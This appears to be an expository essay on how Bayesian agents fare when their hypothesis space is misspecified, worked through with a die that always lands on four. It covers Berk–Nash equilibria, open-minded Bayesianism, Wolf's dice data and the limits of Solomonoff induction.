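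Schervish's argument is stronger against the forecaster who treats the die as fair. To that forecaster, ten fours are as likely as any other sequence of ten rolls, with a probability of about 1 in 60 million. They look suspicious only to someone who can imagine a loaded die. A natural test is to count how often the most common face comes up, and a fair die has about a 1 in 10 million chance of showing the same face on all ten rolls, but nobody would choose that test without loaded dice in mind.

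Still, "some face comes up too often" is too vague for Bayes' rule to use, because it doesn't assign a probability to any sequence of rolls. It is enough for the check, which requires only a suspicion about where the model might fail. To follow Schervish's advice, the forecaster would first have to specify how the die might be loaded and how likely each possibility is.

A Bayesian might add a single hypothesis called "none of the above". Gelman and Shalizi object that it would have to assign a probability to the data, and that including it would generally change the posterior substantially. On the equal softened die, its effect depends on the probability it gives to four, which its name doesn't specify. Suppose its prior is 1%. If it gives every face a probability of 1/6, it overtakes the other two hypotheses combined after two fours. If it gives four a probability of 0.01, it stays at 1%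 however many fours are rolled.

### When the agent's own actions hide the evidence

The agent with the die sees the same rolls whatever it does. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, calls this exogenous learning and contrasts it with endogenous learning, in which the agent's actions affect its data. For example, a shop that sets its own prices only learns how many customers buy at the prices it has tried.

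*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes where beliefs and behaviour can settle in such cases. An agent is in a Berk–Nash equilibrium if its action is the best one given its beliefs, and it gives probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the data that this action generates. With the unequal softened die, "six" is the best available hypothesis whatever the agent does, so in equilibrium the agent bets on six and loses.

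Equilibrium is harder to reach when actions affect the data. *Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) gives an example adapted from the economist Yaw Nyarko. A seller can charge 2 or 10, and average sales are 42 minus four times the price. The low price is better because it brings in 68 on average, while the high price brings in only 20. But the seller considers only formulas in which average sales are a number between 28 and 32, minus between 1.5 and 2.5 times the price.

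If the seller always charges 2, average sales are 34. The closest available formula is 32 minus 1.5 times the price, which predicts sales of 29. It also predicts sales of 17 at the high price of 10, for revenue of 170, so the seller raises the price. Average sales then fall to 2, and the closest formula becomes 28 minus 2.5 times the price. That formula predicts revenue of 46 at the low price and 30 at the high price, so the seller lowers the price again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which a quarter of sellers charge the low price. The closest formula is then 30 minus 2.5 times the price, which predicts revenue of 50 at either price.

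This seller could still discover the fault. In equilibrium, the formula predicts sales of 25 at the low price, while the actual average is 34. Sales vary with a standard deviation of only 1, so a predictive check would find the discrepancy almost immediately.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, an agent cannot detect its error from its own data. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium in which some hypothesis in the space correctly predicts the results of every action the agent takes, though perhaps not of the actions it avoids. Ba's example is an investor who is extremely pessimistic about the stock market. She keeps her money in safe assets, which perform as she expects, so her expected and actual losses agree and no check on her own data can reveal the mistake. An extremely optimistic investor, by contrast, buys shares and gradually learns how the market really behaves.

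An agent can also lose evidence by ignoring it. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite work by Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein on agents who pay attention only to events that are relevant under their model. In the equal softened version of the die, a four has no effect on the odds between "one" and "six", so an agent that remembered only what it needed for updating would forget every four and lose all the evidence that its hypotheses are wrong.

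### When agents abandon a wrong model

Economists have also studied agents that can replace their whole hypothesis space, which they call a model. Ba's agent uses one model and switches to a competing model when the probability that the competing model gave to all the data so far is larger than the current model's by a fixed factor.

Suppose the factor is 100, the agent starts with the unequal softened hypotheses, and the competing model is a fair die. Two fours have probability 0.00025 under the first model and 1/36 under the second. The ratio is 111, which exceeds 100, so the agent switches after the second roll. Its loss falls from about 5.8 bits per roll to 2.58. If the competing model is instead the equal softened pair, which never gives four a probability above 0.01, the agent never switches. Ba's rule compares models only with one another, so it shares the posterior's weakness. Ba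 contrasts it with a rule by Cho and Kasa, whose agent compares its forecasts with the outcomes.

Ba says that a model persists against a competitor if there is a positive chance that the agent eventually keeps it forever. A wrong model can persist even against the true one. To persist against every possible competitor, it must have a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent's behaviour has a positive chance of reaching and staying in. The agent's prior must also be concentrated near the beliefs that support this equilibrium. A later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, adds that a simple wrong model with such a prior can be more persistent than a complex correct one. The softened hypotheses about the die have no self-confirming equilibrium, because neither predicts the rolls correctly, whatever the agent does.

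Fudenberg and Lanzani study what happens when a few people in a population begin to consider a larger set of hypotheses. In this population, models spread if they lead people to actions with higher payoffs, so a model that fits the data better won't necessarily spread. In one example, workers choose an effort level of 3, 4 or 5 under a tax that rises steeply above a certain income. The best choice is 4, but workers who assume a single tax rate estimate it at 21% and choose 5, because they mistake the average rate for the rate on additional income.

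A few workers then allow for a tax rate that rises steadily with income. Their model fits better, but all the data come from people who chose 5 and have incomes close to the threshold. These workers therefore overestimate how steeply the tax rises in general, and they choose 3. They end up worse off than the workers who chose 5, so the better-fitting model dies out.

If the few people add the true hypothesis instead, the old behaviour persists only if it was already optimal or self-confirming. Among gamblers on the die, those who added "always four" would win every bet, while the others would keep losing by betting on six. But people may rarely make such a large change. Fudenberg and Lanzani cite experiments by Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel in which people with wrong models made small adjustments in response to unexplained evidence and usually didn't reach the correct model.

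An agent can also keep its hypotheses but trust them less. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that values each action as follows:

value = Σ posterior of q × min over p of [expected payoff under p + D(p||q)/λ]

For each hypothesis q, the agent imagines an opponent who replaces q with a less favourable distribution p and incurs a penalty that grows with the divergence between them. The agent's distrust is measured by λ. When λ is close to 0, the penalty is so large that the agent in effect trusts its hypotheses. When λ is large, the penalty is small and the agent prepares for the worst. Suppose the agent is sure of the hypothesis "six", which gives a six a 90% chance, and can buy a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if a six comes up. With complete trust, it expects a profit of 40 cents. If λ is above about 4.4, with payoffs in dollars and the divergence in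 natural logarithms, the agent refuses the ticket.

Lanzani's agent sets λ by how well its hypotheses explain past data. It compares the probability they assigned to the data with the probability under the best of a wider set of distributions. On the noisier die that lands on four 90% of the time, the gap between the logarithms of these probabilities grows by about 4.83 bits per roll on average.

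The outcome depends on how strictly the agent judges this gap. A lenient agent blames it on chance and ends up in a Berk–Nash equilibrium, where it buys tickets on six forever. A demanding agent overreacts to the failures and ends up choosing whatever is best in the worst case. Between these extremes is an agent that Lanzani calls statistically sophisticated. Lanzani proves that only this type both gets at least the payoff a cautious agent could guarantee when its hypotheses are wrong and avoids long-run regret when one of them is right. It would not keep losing money on six, because it could guarantee itself a payoff of zero by not betting.

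The sophisticated agent's behaviour doesn't always settle down. Lanzani applies the theory to a central bank that alternates between cautious and aggressive monetary policy. The bank's models fit the results of the cautious policy well, so the bank regains trust in them and tries the aggressive policy. The models fit the results of that policy badly, so the bank becomes cautious again. This cycle can't happen with the die, because it lands on four whether or not the agent buys a ticket.

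## Adding hypotheses: what it repairs and what it costs

An agent that has noticed its hypotheses are faulty still needs better ones. For this die, it needs at least one that gives four a high probability, and it can get one without guessing in advance which face the die favours.

### Every fixed set of face probabilities

Suppose the agent considers every possible set of probabilities for the six faces, with the probabilities fixed from roll to roll. This space contains "always four", the fair die, both softened hypotheses and infinitely many others. The agent's prior is uniform, so it favours none of them before the first roll.

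Write p for the probability that a hypothesis gives to four. The other five faces share the remaining 1 − p, so a larger p leaves fewer ways to divide the rest. Under the uniform prior, p has the density 5(1 − p)⁴. The exponent is 4 because only four of the other five probabilities can vary freely, and the factor of 5 makes the total probability 1. A hypothesis gives n fours in a row a probability of pⁿ, and averaging this over the prior gives:

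probability of n fours = ∫₀¹ pⁿ × 5(1 − p)⁴ dp = 120 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4)(n + 5))

The forecast for the next four is the probability of n + 1 fours divided by the probability of n fours. Most of the factors cancel:

forecast for four after n fours = (n + 1) / (n + 6)

More generally, a face that has come up k times in n rolls gets a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 6), as if the agent had seen each face once before the first roll. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the two-outcome version, known as the rule of succession, in the eighteenth century.

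| Fours seen | Forecast for four | Divergence (bits) | Total loss so far (bits) | Total loss of the equal softened agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 2.58 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 1.81 | 2.58 | 6.64 |
| 10 | 0.688 | 0.54 | 11.6 | 66.4 |
| 100 | 0.953 | 0.07 | 26.5 | 664 |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.007 | 42.9 | 6,644 |

After n fours, the divergence is log₂((n + 6)/(n + 1)), which approaches 0 as n grows, so the error floor is gone. The total loss is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability of the whole sequence. For 1,000 fours, that is log₂(1,001 × 1,002 × 1,003 × 1,004 × 1,005 / 120), or about 43 bits. The equal softened agent loses more than that in its first seven rolls.

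The total loss still grows without limit, by about 5 bits each time the number of rolls doubles, because the agent has to keep narrowing down the hypotheses around "always four".

The agent with the six hypotheses "always one" through "always six" is certain of four after one roll, while the agent with the wider space needs 494 fours before its forecast for four reaches 0.99. But if the second roll is a five, the faster agent has no posterior, while the slower one gives four and five a probability of 1/4 each and can keep updating.

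### A reserve of one per cent

The agent can keep its old hypotheses and still benefit from the wider space. Suppose the two equal softened hypotheses keep 99% of the prior between them and the wider space gets 1%. After n fours, the odds in favour of the wider space are the ratio of 0.01 times its probability of n fours to 0.99 × 0.01ⁿ.

| Fours seen | Posterior of the wider space | Forecast for four |
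|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.012 |
| 1 | 14% | 0.050 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.312 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.442 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 0.688 |

Over 1,000 rolls, this agent loses about 50 bits, of which 43 come from the wider space and log₂ 100 = 6.6 from its 1% prior. If "one" or "six" had been right instead, reserving that 1% would have added less than 0.02 bits to the agent's loss, since reducing the prior of the old hypotheses to 99% adds only log₂(1/0.99). The reserve could be much smaller, because even with a prior of one in a million, the wider space reaches a posterior probability of 98% after five fours.

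Reserving a little prior probability for a wider space of hypotheses therefore protects against misspecification and worsens predictions only slightly if the original hypotheses were adequate. The added hypotheses must assign definite probabilities to the rolls, because Bayes' rule cannot update without them. The wider space here gives a four on the first roll a probability of 1/6 and fours on the first two rolls a probability of 1/21.

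### A hypothesis with no content

An agent may suspect that its list of hypotheses is incomplete without knowing what is missing. The philosopher Abner Shimony introduced a "catch-all" hypothesis, which covers everything that nobody has yet seriously proposed. But this hypothesis doesn't specify how likely the die is to land on four.

Write τ for the prior of the catch-all and x for the unknown probability that it gives to the rolls. In the equal softened version, the posterior of "six" after ten fours is then:

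½(1 − τ) × 10⁻²⁰ / ((1 − τ) × 10⁻²⁰ + τx)

Even if τ is 1%, this posterior can be anything from almost 0, if the catch-all gives the fours a probability of 1, to 1/2, if it gives them a probability of 0. The agent can still calculate the odds between "one" and "six", because the unknown terms cancel, but it can't calculate how likely either is to be true or what to forecast for the next roll.

In 2016, the philosophers Wenmackers and Romeijn built a theory called open-minded Bayesianism around this idea. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) compare its versions in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*. In the "vocal" version, the agent keeps the symbols τ and x in every calculation. Sterkenburg and de Heide ask whether these symbols stand for numbers unknown to the agent or for no numbers at all. If τ has no value, it can't limit how much probability the agent later takes from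 it.

A "silent" agent leaves the catch-all out and calculates everything as if one of its current hypotheses were true. This is closer to what statisticians do, since they usually work within a model without claiming it is correct.

### Adding hypotheses during learning

Both agents can add a hypothesis at any time, which a standard Bayesian agent can't do. When the silent agent adds one, it chooses a posterior for it, say 20%, and multiplies the posteriors of all the old hypotheses by 0.8, so the odds among the old hypotheses stay the same. Dennis Lindley called this kind of step "extending the conversation", and *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) notes that adding a model leaves the ratios among the old ones unchanged.

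Wenmackers and Romeijn worried that the silent agent's choice of 20% need not reflect the data at all, so they preferred a hybrid agent. This agent stays silent while it learns from data. When a new hypothesis arrives, it takes a prior for that hypothesis out of the catch-all's prior, then calculates the posterior the hypothesis would have had if it had been on the list from the start.

Their running example is a food inspector who tests five dishes for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the first hypothesis and 0.00032 under the second, so she is almost certain that the kitchen is neglecting its precautions. The result then prompts her to consider a third hypothesis, that her test strips are contaminated and always give a positive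 result. If the three hypotheses have equal priors, the third is now 3,125 times as probable as the second.

None of this explains how she came to think of the test strips. The theory takes new hypotheses as given, but psychologists have tried to model how people come up with them. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) describes work by Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman in which a reasoner with limited resources proposes and evaluates one hypothesis after another. The hypotheses the reasoner reaches depend on the path of the search, even though the evidence stays the same.

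### An endless supply of false hypotheses

By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, a standard Bayesian agent with the truth on its list will eventually forecast well. An open-minded agent has the same guarantee once somebody has proposed the truth, provided that only finitely many hypotheses arrive afterwards, because after the last one it is a standard Bayesian agent. But the agent gets no signal that it has found the truth and can stop adding hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that if hypotheses keep arriving, both the silent and the hybrid agent can fail, even after the truth has been proposed.

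The silent agent can easily fail this way. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the agent already has this hypothesis. Someone repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis that assigns probability 1 to tails on the next toss, and the agent gives each one a posterior of 20%. The agent's forecast for tails then jumps to at least 20% each time, so it never settles at the true value of 10%.

The hybrid agent seems safer, because it has a limited supply of prior probability for new hypotheses. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that the limit isn't enough. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives this hypothesis a prior of 1/2 and the catch-all the other 1/2. After ten tosses, somebody proposes a hypothesis that fits them perfectly, giving that exact sequence a probability of 1, and that gives heads a 90% chance on the next toss. The agent takes a prior of 1/4 for it from the catch-all. The true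 hypothesis gave the ten tosses a probability of only 1/1,024, so the odds in favour of the new one are:

(1/4 × 1) / (1/2 × 1/1,024) = 512 to 1

The agent now forecasts heads on the next toss with a probability of about 0.9. Suppose the new hypothesis treats every toss after that as fair. Ten tosses later, somebody proposes another hypothesis that fits all the tosses so far and again gives heads a 90% chance on the next one. Its prior is only 1/8, but the previous hypothesis gave the last ten tosses a probability below 1/500, so the latest one is now more than 250 times as probable as the previous one. Each new prior is half the last, so ten tosses are always enough to give the next hypothesis a similar advantage. This can continue forever without using up the prior probability, and the agent's forecasts never settle at 1/2, even though the truth has had a prior of 1/2 from the beginning.

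In this example, the later theories end up with too much probability. The philosopher John Earman worried about the opposite problem, that later theories would get priors too small for them ever to compete.

The hybrid agent is safe with the die that always lands on four. "Always four" gives the past rolls a probability of 1, so no invented hypothesis can fit them better. Once "always four" is on the list, the limited supply of prior probability does keep new hypotheses from gaining too much weight. The agent is at risk when outcomes involve chance, because a false hypothesis can then fit the past better than the true one does.

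### Counting the same rolls twice

The fair-coin example depends on how the agent credits a hypothesis for data its proposer had already seen. Suppose a fair die has produced an irregular sequence of ten rolls. Someone who has seen the sequence proposes a new hypothesis, that the die was bound to produce exactly those rolls, and the agent gives it a prior of 1%. The fair-die hypothesis gave the sequence a probability of about 1 in 60 million, so the new hypothesis has a posterior above 99.999%.

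The mistake is in the 1% prior. Before the first roll, the agent had no reason to favor this hypothesis over any of the other roughly 60 million of its kind, one for each possible sequence. The agent gave it 1% only because it matches the rolls, so updating on those rolls counts them twice. Critics of retroactive priors call this "double counting".

Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no credit for fitting past data. Their "forward-looking" agent replaces the probability the hypothesis would have given to the old data with the probability the agent's own forecasts gave to them. The new hypothesis therefore enters with a posterior equal to its prior, and only later data can raise it. They adapted the idea from online learning, where a forecaster combines the predictions of experts who don't all give advice every time.

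The agent also keeps the limited supply of prior probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, under both restrictions, once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, the agent's forecast for the next outcome converges with probability 1 to the true probability, even if false hypotheses keep arriving forever. They prove this by showing that the agent's successive forecasts, taken together, still contain a grain of truth. They suspect that the agent's forecasts of the entire future also converge, but they haven't proved it.

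The restriction delays learning only slightly in the die example. Suppose the equal softened agent has seen ten fours and then adds "always four" with a prior of 1%. A hybrid agent would immediately become almost certain of it. The forward-looking agent gives it only 1% and forecasts the next four with a probability of about 0.02. Each further four multiplies the odds by 100, so "always four" reaches 50% after one more roll and 99% after two.

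This restriction is more serious when little new evidence is likely to arrive. *Ambiguity aversion, modern Bayesianism and small worlds* quotes the philosopher Clark Glymour, who pointed out that scientists often support new theories with old evidence. For example, Einstein argued for his theory of gravity in 1915 by explaining an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. A standard Bayesian agent can't count this as support, because it already gives the anomaly a probability of 1. Updating on the anomaly therefore multiplies the theory's probability by 1/1, which changes nothing.

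Wenmackers and Romeijn see it as an advantage of their theory that old evidence can support new hypotheses. The forward-looking agent gives up this advantage because it ignores such support. It would not have counted the anomaly as evidence for Einstein's theory, and it does not count ten fours as evidence for "always four", even though they are.

One could instead give a new hypothesis credit for old evidence but choose its prior by a rule that ignores the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes a prior of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest description as a computer program. The agent then updates on all the data as if it had considered the hypothesis from the start. Describing an arbitrary sequence of ten rolls takes about 26 bits, so the low prior roughly cancels the advantage of fitting the sequence perfectly. "Always four"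 has the same short description however many rolls it explains, so it keeps its advantage. However, the rule requires finding the shortest description, and no program can do this for every hypothesis.

### What width costs

Adding hypotheses can repair an agent's forecasts, but an agent with more hypotheses needs more data to choose among them. Suppose the softened hypothesis "one" is exactly right, and 1,000 rolls produce 950 ones and ten of each other face. Compared with someone who knew the truth from the start, the equal softened agent loses 1 extra bit, while the agent with every fixed set of face probabilities loses about 28 extra bits because it has to learn five separate numbers from the rolls.

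Even this wide space leaves out any die whose probabilities change from roll to roll, such as one that alternates between four and five. To detect such patterns, the agent could let the probabilities depend on the previous face, but it would then have thirty numbers to learn instead of five. If 1,000 rolls of a fair die showed every pair of successive faces about equally often, the extra loss would rise from about 19 bits to about 77.

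An agent also risks overfitting, or mistaking accidents in the data for lasting features, if it picks the single best-fitting hypothesis from a wide space instead of averaging. After twelve rolls of a fair die, there is a 56% chance that at least one face hasn't come up. The best-fitting hypothesis gives that face a probability of 0, so the agent's loss will be infinite when the face appears. An agent that averages with a uniform prior gives the face a probability of 1/18.

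When an agent compares whole spaces of hypotheses, averaging can make it favour a false hypothesis over the wide space, even though the wide space contains the truth. Suppose a die lands on four 20% of the time and on each other face 16% of the time, and that the counts match these probabilities exactly. After 650 rolls, the data favour the fair-die hypothesis over the wide space by about 17,000 to 1. The data don't favour the wide space until about 4,500 rolls. Most of its hypotheses describe dice far more heavily loaded than this one, and their poor fit lowers the space's average likelihood.

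Huisman (2022) objected to this kind of behaviour. He thought that the expected evidence for a true hypothesis should never fall as the sample grows, and concluded that the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models assigned to the data, isn't a valid measure of evidence. *This behavior strikes us as ideal*, a reply to Huisman, attributes the behaviour to the wide prior. It calls the penalty on such priors the "price of vagueness" and defends it as a form of Ockham's razor. Without the penalty, data could never support a simple hypothesis such as "the die is fair" over a wider space that contains it, because the wider space always includes a hypothesis that fits the data at least as well.

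### Real dice

Betancourt (2024), in *Die Another Bayes*, studied "skew dice", which have six identical but slanted faces. Their makers argue that this symmetry makes them fair, which assumes precise manufacture and even density. Ten people rolled twelve of the dice a total of 1,682 times. Threes and fours came up slightly more often than the fair-die hypothesis predicts, and ones and sixes slightly less often. Betancourt then fitted a model that allowed any fixed set of face probabilities, with a uniform prior. This model reproduced the counts, but its posterior stayed close to 1/6 for every face.

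After 1,682 rolls with nearly even counts, the fair-die hypothesis would have an advantage of about 2 million to 1 over the wide space. The mild unevenness Betancourt found is therefore probably too small to make the wide space the better choice for those dice.

A much larger record gives a different result. In the mid-nineteenth century, the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and wrote down every outcome. His white die landed on one 3,246 times, two 3,449 times, three 2,897 times, four 2,841 times, five 3,635 times and six 3,932 times. A fair die would land on each face about 3,333 times, with a standard deviation of about 53, so the count of sixes is more than eleven standard deviations too high.

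The physicist Edwin Jaynes suggested two physical causes of bias in a die. A die maker can easily cut a square cross-section but may have trouble making the third dimension match, which would make one pair of opposite faces more or less likely than the other four. The maker also hollows out the pips, so the face with six pips loses more material than the opposite face with one. This makes the six side lighter, so it tends to land on top.

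Each cause suggests a restricted space of hypotheses. The following table compares several spaces by the average probability they give to Wolf's counts, with a uniform prior over each space's free parameters.

| Hypothesis space | Free numbers | Probability of Wolf's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fair die | 0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Three and four equally likely, the other faces equally likely | 1 | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
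| The same, but one and six may differ from each other | 2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| The same, but two and five may also differ | 3 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Each pair of opposite faces has its own probability | 2 | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Any six probabilities | 5 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The fair-die hypothesis does worst by far. The best space combines both physical causes and gives the counts about 6,000 times the probability that the fully general space does. In the best space, one and six together are as likely as two and five together, so the only free parameters are the share of threes and fours and the split between one and six.

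The general space contains every hypothesis in the narrower one, so its best hypothesis must fit at least as well, and it gives the counts about 20 times the probability. But it also contains many more hypotheses that fit badly. The average probability its hypotheses give the counts is about a billionth of its best value, compared with about 1/8,500 for the narrower space. The narrower space has the higher average because the hypotheses it excludes are mostly ones that don't match Wolf's die.

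Having few free parameters isn't enough by itself. The space that gives each pair of opposite faces its own probability also has two, but it does about 10¹⁴ times worse because it forces one and six to be equally likely. The restrictions have to match the actual die, and knowing how people make dice helps in choosing them.

The comparison has a weakness, since Jaynes proposed these causes long after Wolf had published the counts. The idea about cutting doesn't predict which pair of faces will be unusual, and the choice of three and four comes from the data. If we divide the prior equally among the three possible pairs to allow for this, the advantage over the general space falls from about 6,000 to about 2,000.

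The physical insight matters less for forecasts than these ratios suggest. Over the 20,000 rolls, an agent that started with the narrower space would have had a loss about 13 bits lower than one that started with the general space. Replacing the fair-die hypothesis with the general space would have reduced the loss by about 165 bits.

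## Whether any hypothesis space can contain everything

### A die that cycles

The space containing every fixed set of face probabilities suited Wolf's dice, but all of its hypotheses treat the rolls as independent. Suppose a die lands on 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in that order, over and over. An agent with this space still gives each face a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 6), where k is the number of times the face has come up in n rolls. The next face is always among those that have come up least often, so the agent never gives it a probability above 1/6. Over 600 rolls the agent loses about 1,568 bits, or 2.61 per roll, while a forecaster who knows the rule loses none. The agent's average loss approaches 2.58 bits per roll as the rolls continue.

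The cycling die shows its six faces equally often, so the fair die is the best available hypothesis, and the agent finds it. The agent expects to lose about 2.58 bits per roll and does, so comparing expected and actual losses reveals no fault. Counting repeats would reveal it quickly, because about 100 in 600 rolls of a fair die match the roll before, while the cycling die never repeats a face.

An agent that lets the probabilities depend on the previous face loses only about 162 bits over the same 600 rolls. But even this agent can't learn a die that shows each face twice in a row (1, 1, 2, 2 and so on). After a one, the next face is a one half the time and a two half the time, so the agent loses about 1 bit per roll however long it watches. An agent that remembers two faces can learn that die, but not one that shows each face three times. For any fixed length of memory, there is a longer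 pattern that the agent can't learn.

### A coin whose runs double

The agent's forecasts converge on these dice, but *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which they don't. A coin lands heads once, tails twice, heads four times and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The agent assumes the flips are independent and at first considers every bias equally likely, so it forecasts by Laplace's rule of succession.

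| Flips seen | Run just ended | Forecast for heads | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 heads | 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 8 tails | 0.353 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 16 heads | 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 1,023 | 512 tails | 0.334 | 1,024 heads |
| 2,047 | 1,024 heads | 0.667 | 2,048 tails |

At the end of every run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the side that won't appear in the next run. That probability takes about a third of the next run to fall back to 1/2.

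The agent nevertheless becomes more and more certain. After 1,023 flips, its posterior for the coin's bias has a mean of 0.334 and a standard deviation of 0.015. After another 1,024 flips, the mean is 0.667 and the standard deviation is 0.010. The share of heads keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, so the best-fitting bias depends on when the agent stops counting. Berk's theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution.

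Again, a slightly wider hypothesis space would fix the forecasts. Over the first 1,023 flips, Laplace's rule has a total log loss of about 944 bits, while an agent that let each flip depend on the one before would have a loss of about 87.

### A prior over every computable hypothesis

All these patterns are easy to program, so an agent could try including every hypothesis that a computer could calculate, as Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) starts with a simple version of this idea. A hypothesis is computable if some program can calculate the probability it gives to any finite sequence of outcomes. Every program is a finite text, so the computable hypotheses form a numbered list, and an agent could give them priors of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The list contains "always four", the cycling die, the doubling runs and every other pattern that a program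 can produce.

If the true distribution is computable, this prior assigns it positive probability, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem the agent's forecasts converge to the truth with probability 1.

The other guarantee holds for any sequence of rolls, whatever process generates it. The earlier bound on total loss now covers every computable forecaster, so the agent loses at most log₂(1/prior) bits more than any of them, where the prior is the one the agent gives that forecaster. If it gives the cycling die a prior of 2⁻⁵⁰, it loses at most 50 bits in total when predicting that die. The agent whose hypotheses are all the fixed sets of face probabilities loses 52 bits on the same die in the first 18 rolls.

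The guarantee about losses matters because the world may not be computable. Mark Schervish remarked in 1985 that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to the statistician's computational limits. Sterkenburg compares the position to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. If every usable method of forecasting is a program, Solomonoff's prior seems to meet this standard, since it does nearly as well as every program. However, no program can calculate its forecasts, so it isn't a usable method.

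### Putnam's diagonal argument

The proof goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 used a similar argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to construct a formal logic of induction. Sterkenburg gives a short version for sequences of zeros and ones, which carries over to a die. Take any program that reads the rolls so far and returns a probability for each face on the next roll. Then build a sequence as follows:

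1. Run the program on an empty record to get its forecast for the first roll.
2. Make the first roll the face with the lowest probability, or the lowest-numbered such face if several tie. The six probabilities add up to 1, so this face has at most 1/6.
3. Run the program on the record so far, and again make the next roll the face with the lowest probability.
4. Repeat the third step forever.

The predictor loses at least 2.58 bits on every roll of this sequence. Yet the sequence is computable, because a second program can contain the predictor and carry out the four steps, and a forecaster who ran that program would lose no bits.

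These steps produce the cycling die when applied to the agent whose hypotheses include every fixed set of face probabilities. The agent first gives all six faces equal probability, so the first roll is a one. The other five faces then tie for the lowest probability, so the next roll is a two. The rolls continue in order through six, after which all the faces tie again. For a coin predicted with Laplace's rule, the same steps produce strictly alternating heads and tails.

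Therefore, no computable predictor can succeed on every computable sequence. The predictor with Solomonoff's prior does, so it can't be computable. The argument applies to any Bayesian agent that a computer can run. If the agent gave the sequence built against it a positive prior w, its total loss on that sequence could never exceed log₂(1/w) bits. But the loss grows by at least 2.58 bits per roll, so the agent's prior for that sequence must be 0. Adding the sequence to the hypothesis space changes the agent's forecasts, and the four steps then produce a different sequence that defeats the new agent. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that no Bayesian agent can include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory.

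The numbered list of computable hypotheses exists, but no program can produce it. Some programs run forever on some inputs, and no general method can separate them from the rest. If a program could list all the computable functions that always return a number as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, then the function g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1 would also be computable and always return a number. But g would differ from every function on the list, so the list would be incomplete.

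### Allowing programs that never finish

Solomonoff had another version that keeps the programs that never finish, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous. In this version, a computer reads random bits as its program and prints outcomes as it goes. The probability of a sequence is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. The chance that the computer reads a particular program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ, so sequences with short programs are more probable. Some programs stop printing partway, so the probabilities of the possible next outcomes can add up to less than 1.

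A program can list every hypothesis of this kind, including the incomplete ones. The combined probability of a sequence is still not computable, but a program can approach it from below by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer.

But to forecast the next outcome, the agent must divide the probability of the sequence with that outcome added by the probability of the sequence so far. The approximations of both probabilities keep rising, so their ratio can go up or down, and nobody can tell how close it is to its final value. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that no program can approach these forecasts from below.

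Sterkenburg proves it with a variation on Putnam's argument. Suppose a program could approach the agent's forecasts from below. We show the agent heads until the program establishes that the forecast for heads is above 1/2. This must happen eventually, because "always heads" is computable and the agent would learn it. We then show one tail, return to heads until the program again establishes that the forecast is above 1/2, and repeat. The resulting sequence is computable, but the agent favours heads just before every tail, so it never learns the pattern, which contradicts its guarantee.

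Anyone who used this method would have to stop the approximation at some point to make a forecast. If the rule for stopping is computable, the result is a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

Solomonoff regarded his method as a "gold standard" that practical methods could approximate. Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor counts as an approximation to it, for some choice of the computer that reads the random bits. The theory gives no reason to prefer one computer over another, and the probabilities that two computers give a particular sequence can differ by any factor. Any approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive. He thinks this leaves only the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and that it would be more useful to think about which assumptions suit the problem. Wolf's dice support his view, because a well-chosen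 narrow space did better on them than the general one.

### Failures that Bayesian agents rule out

By Doob's theorem, a Bayesian agent is certain in advance that it will learn the truth. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that this certainty counts against Bayesianism itself. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.)

His main examples are questions that no finite amount of data can settle, such as whether a coin will eventually land heads forever. Suppose an agent gives a prior of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the coin is fair, 1/4 to the sequence of all heads, and 1/2 × 4⁻ʲ to each sequence whose last tail is on flip j. These priors add up to 1, and every finite sequence of flips has positive probability. If the most recent tail in n flips was on flip j, the odds that the coin will eventually land heads forever are about 2ⁿ⁻²ʲ to 1.

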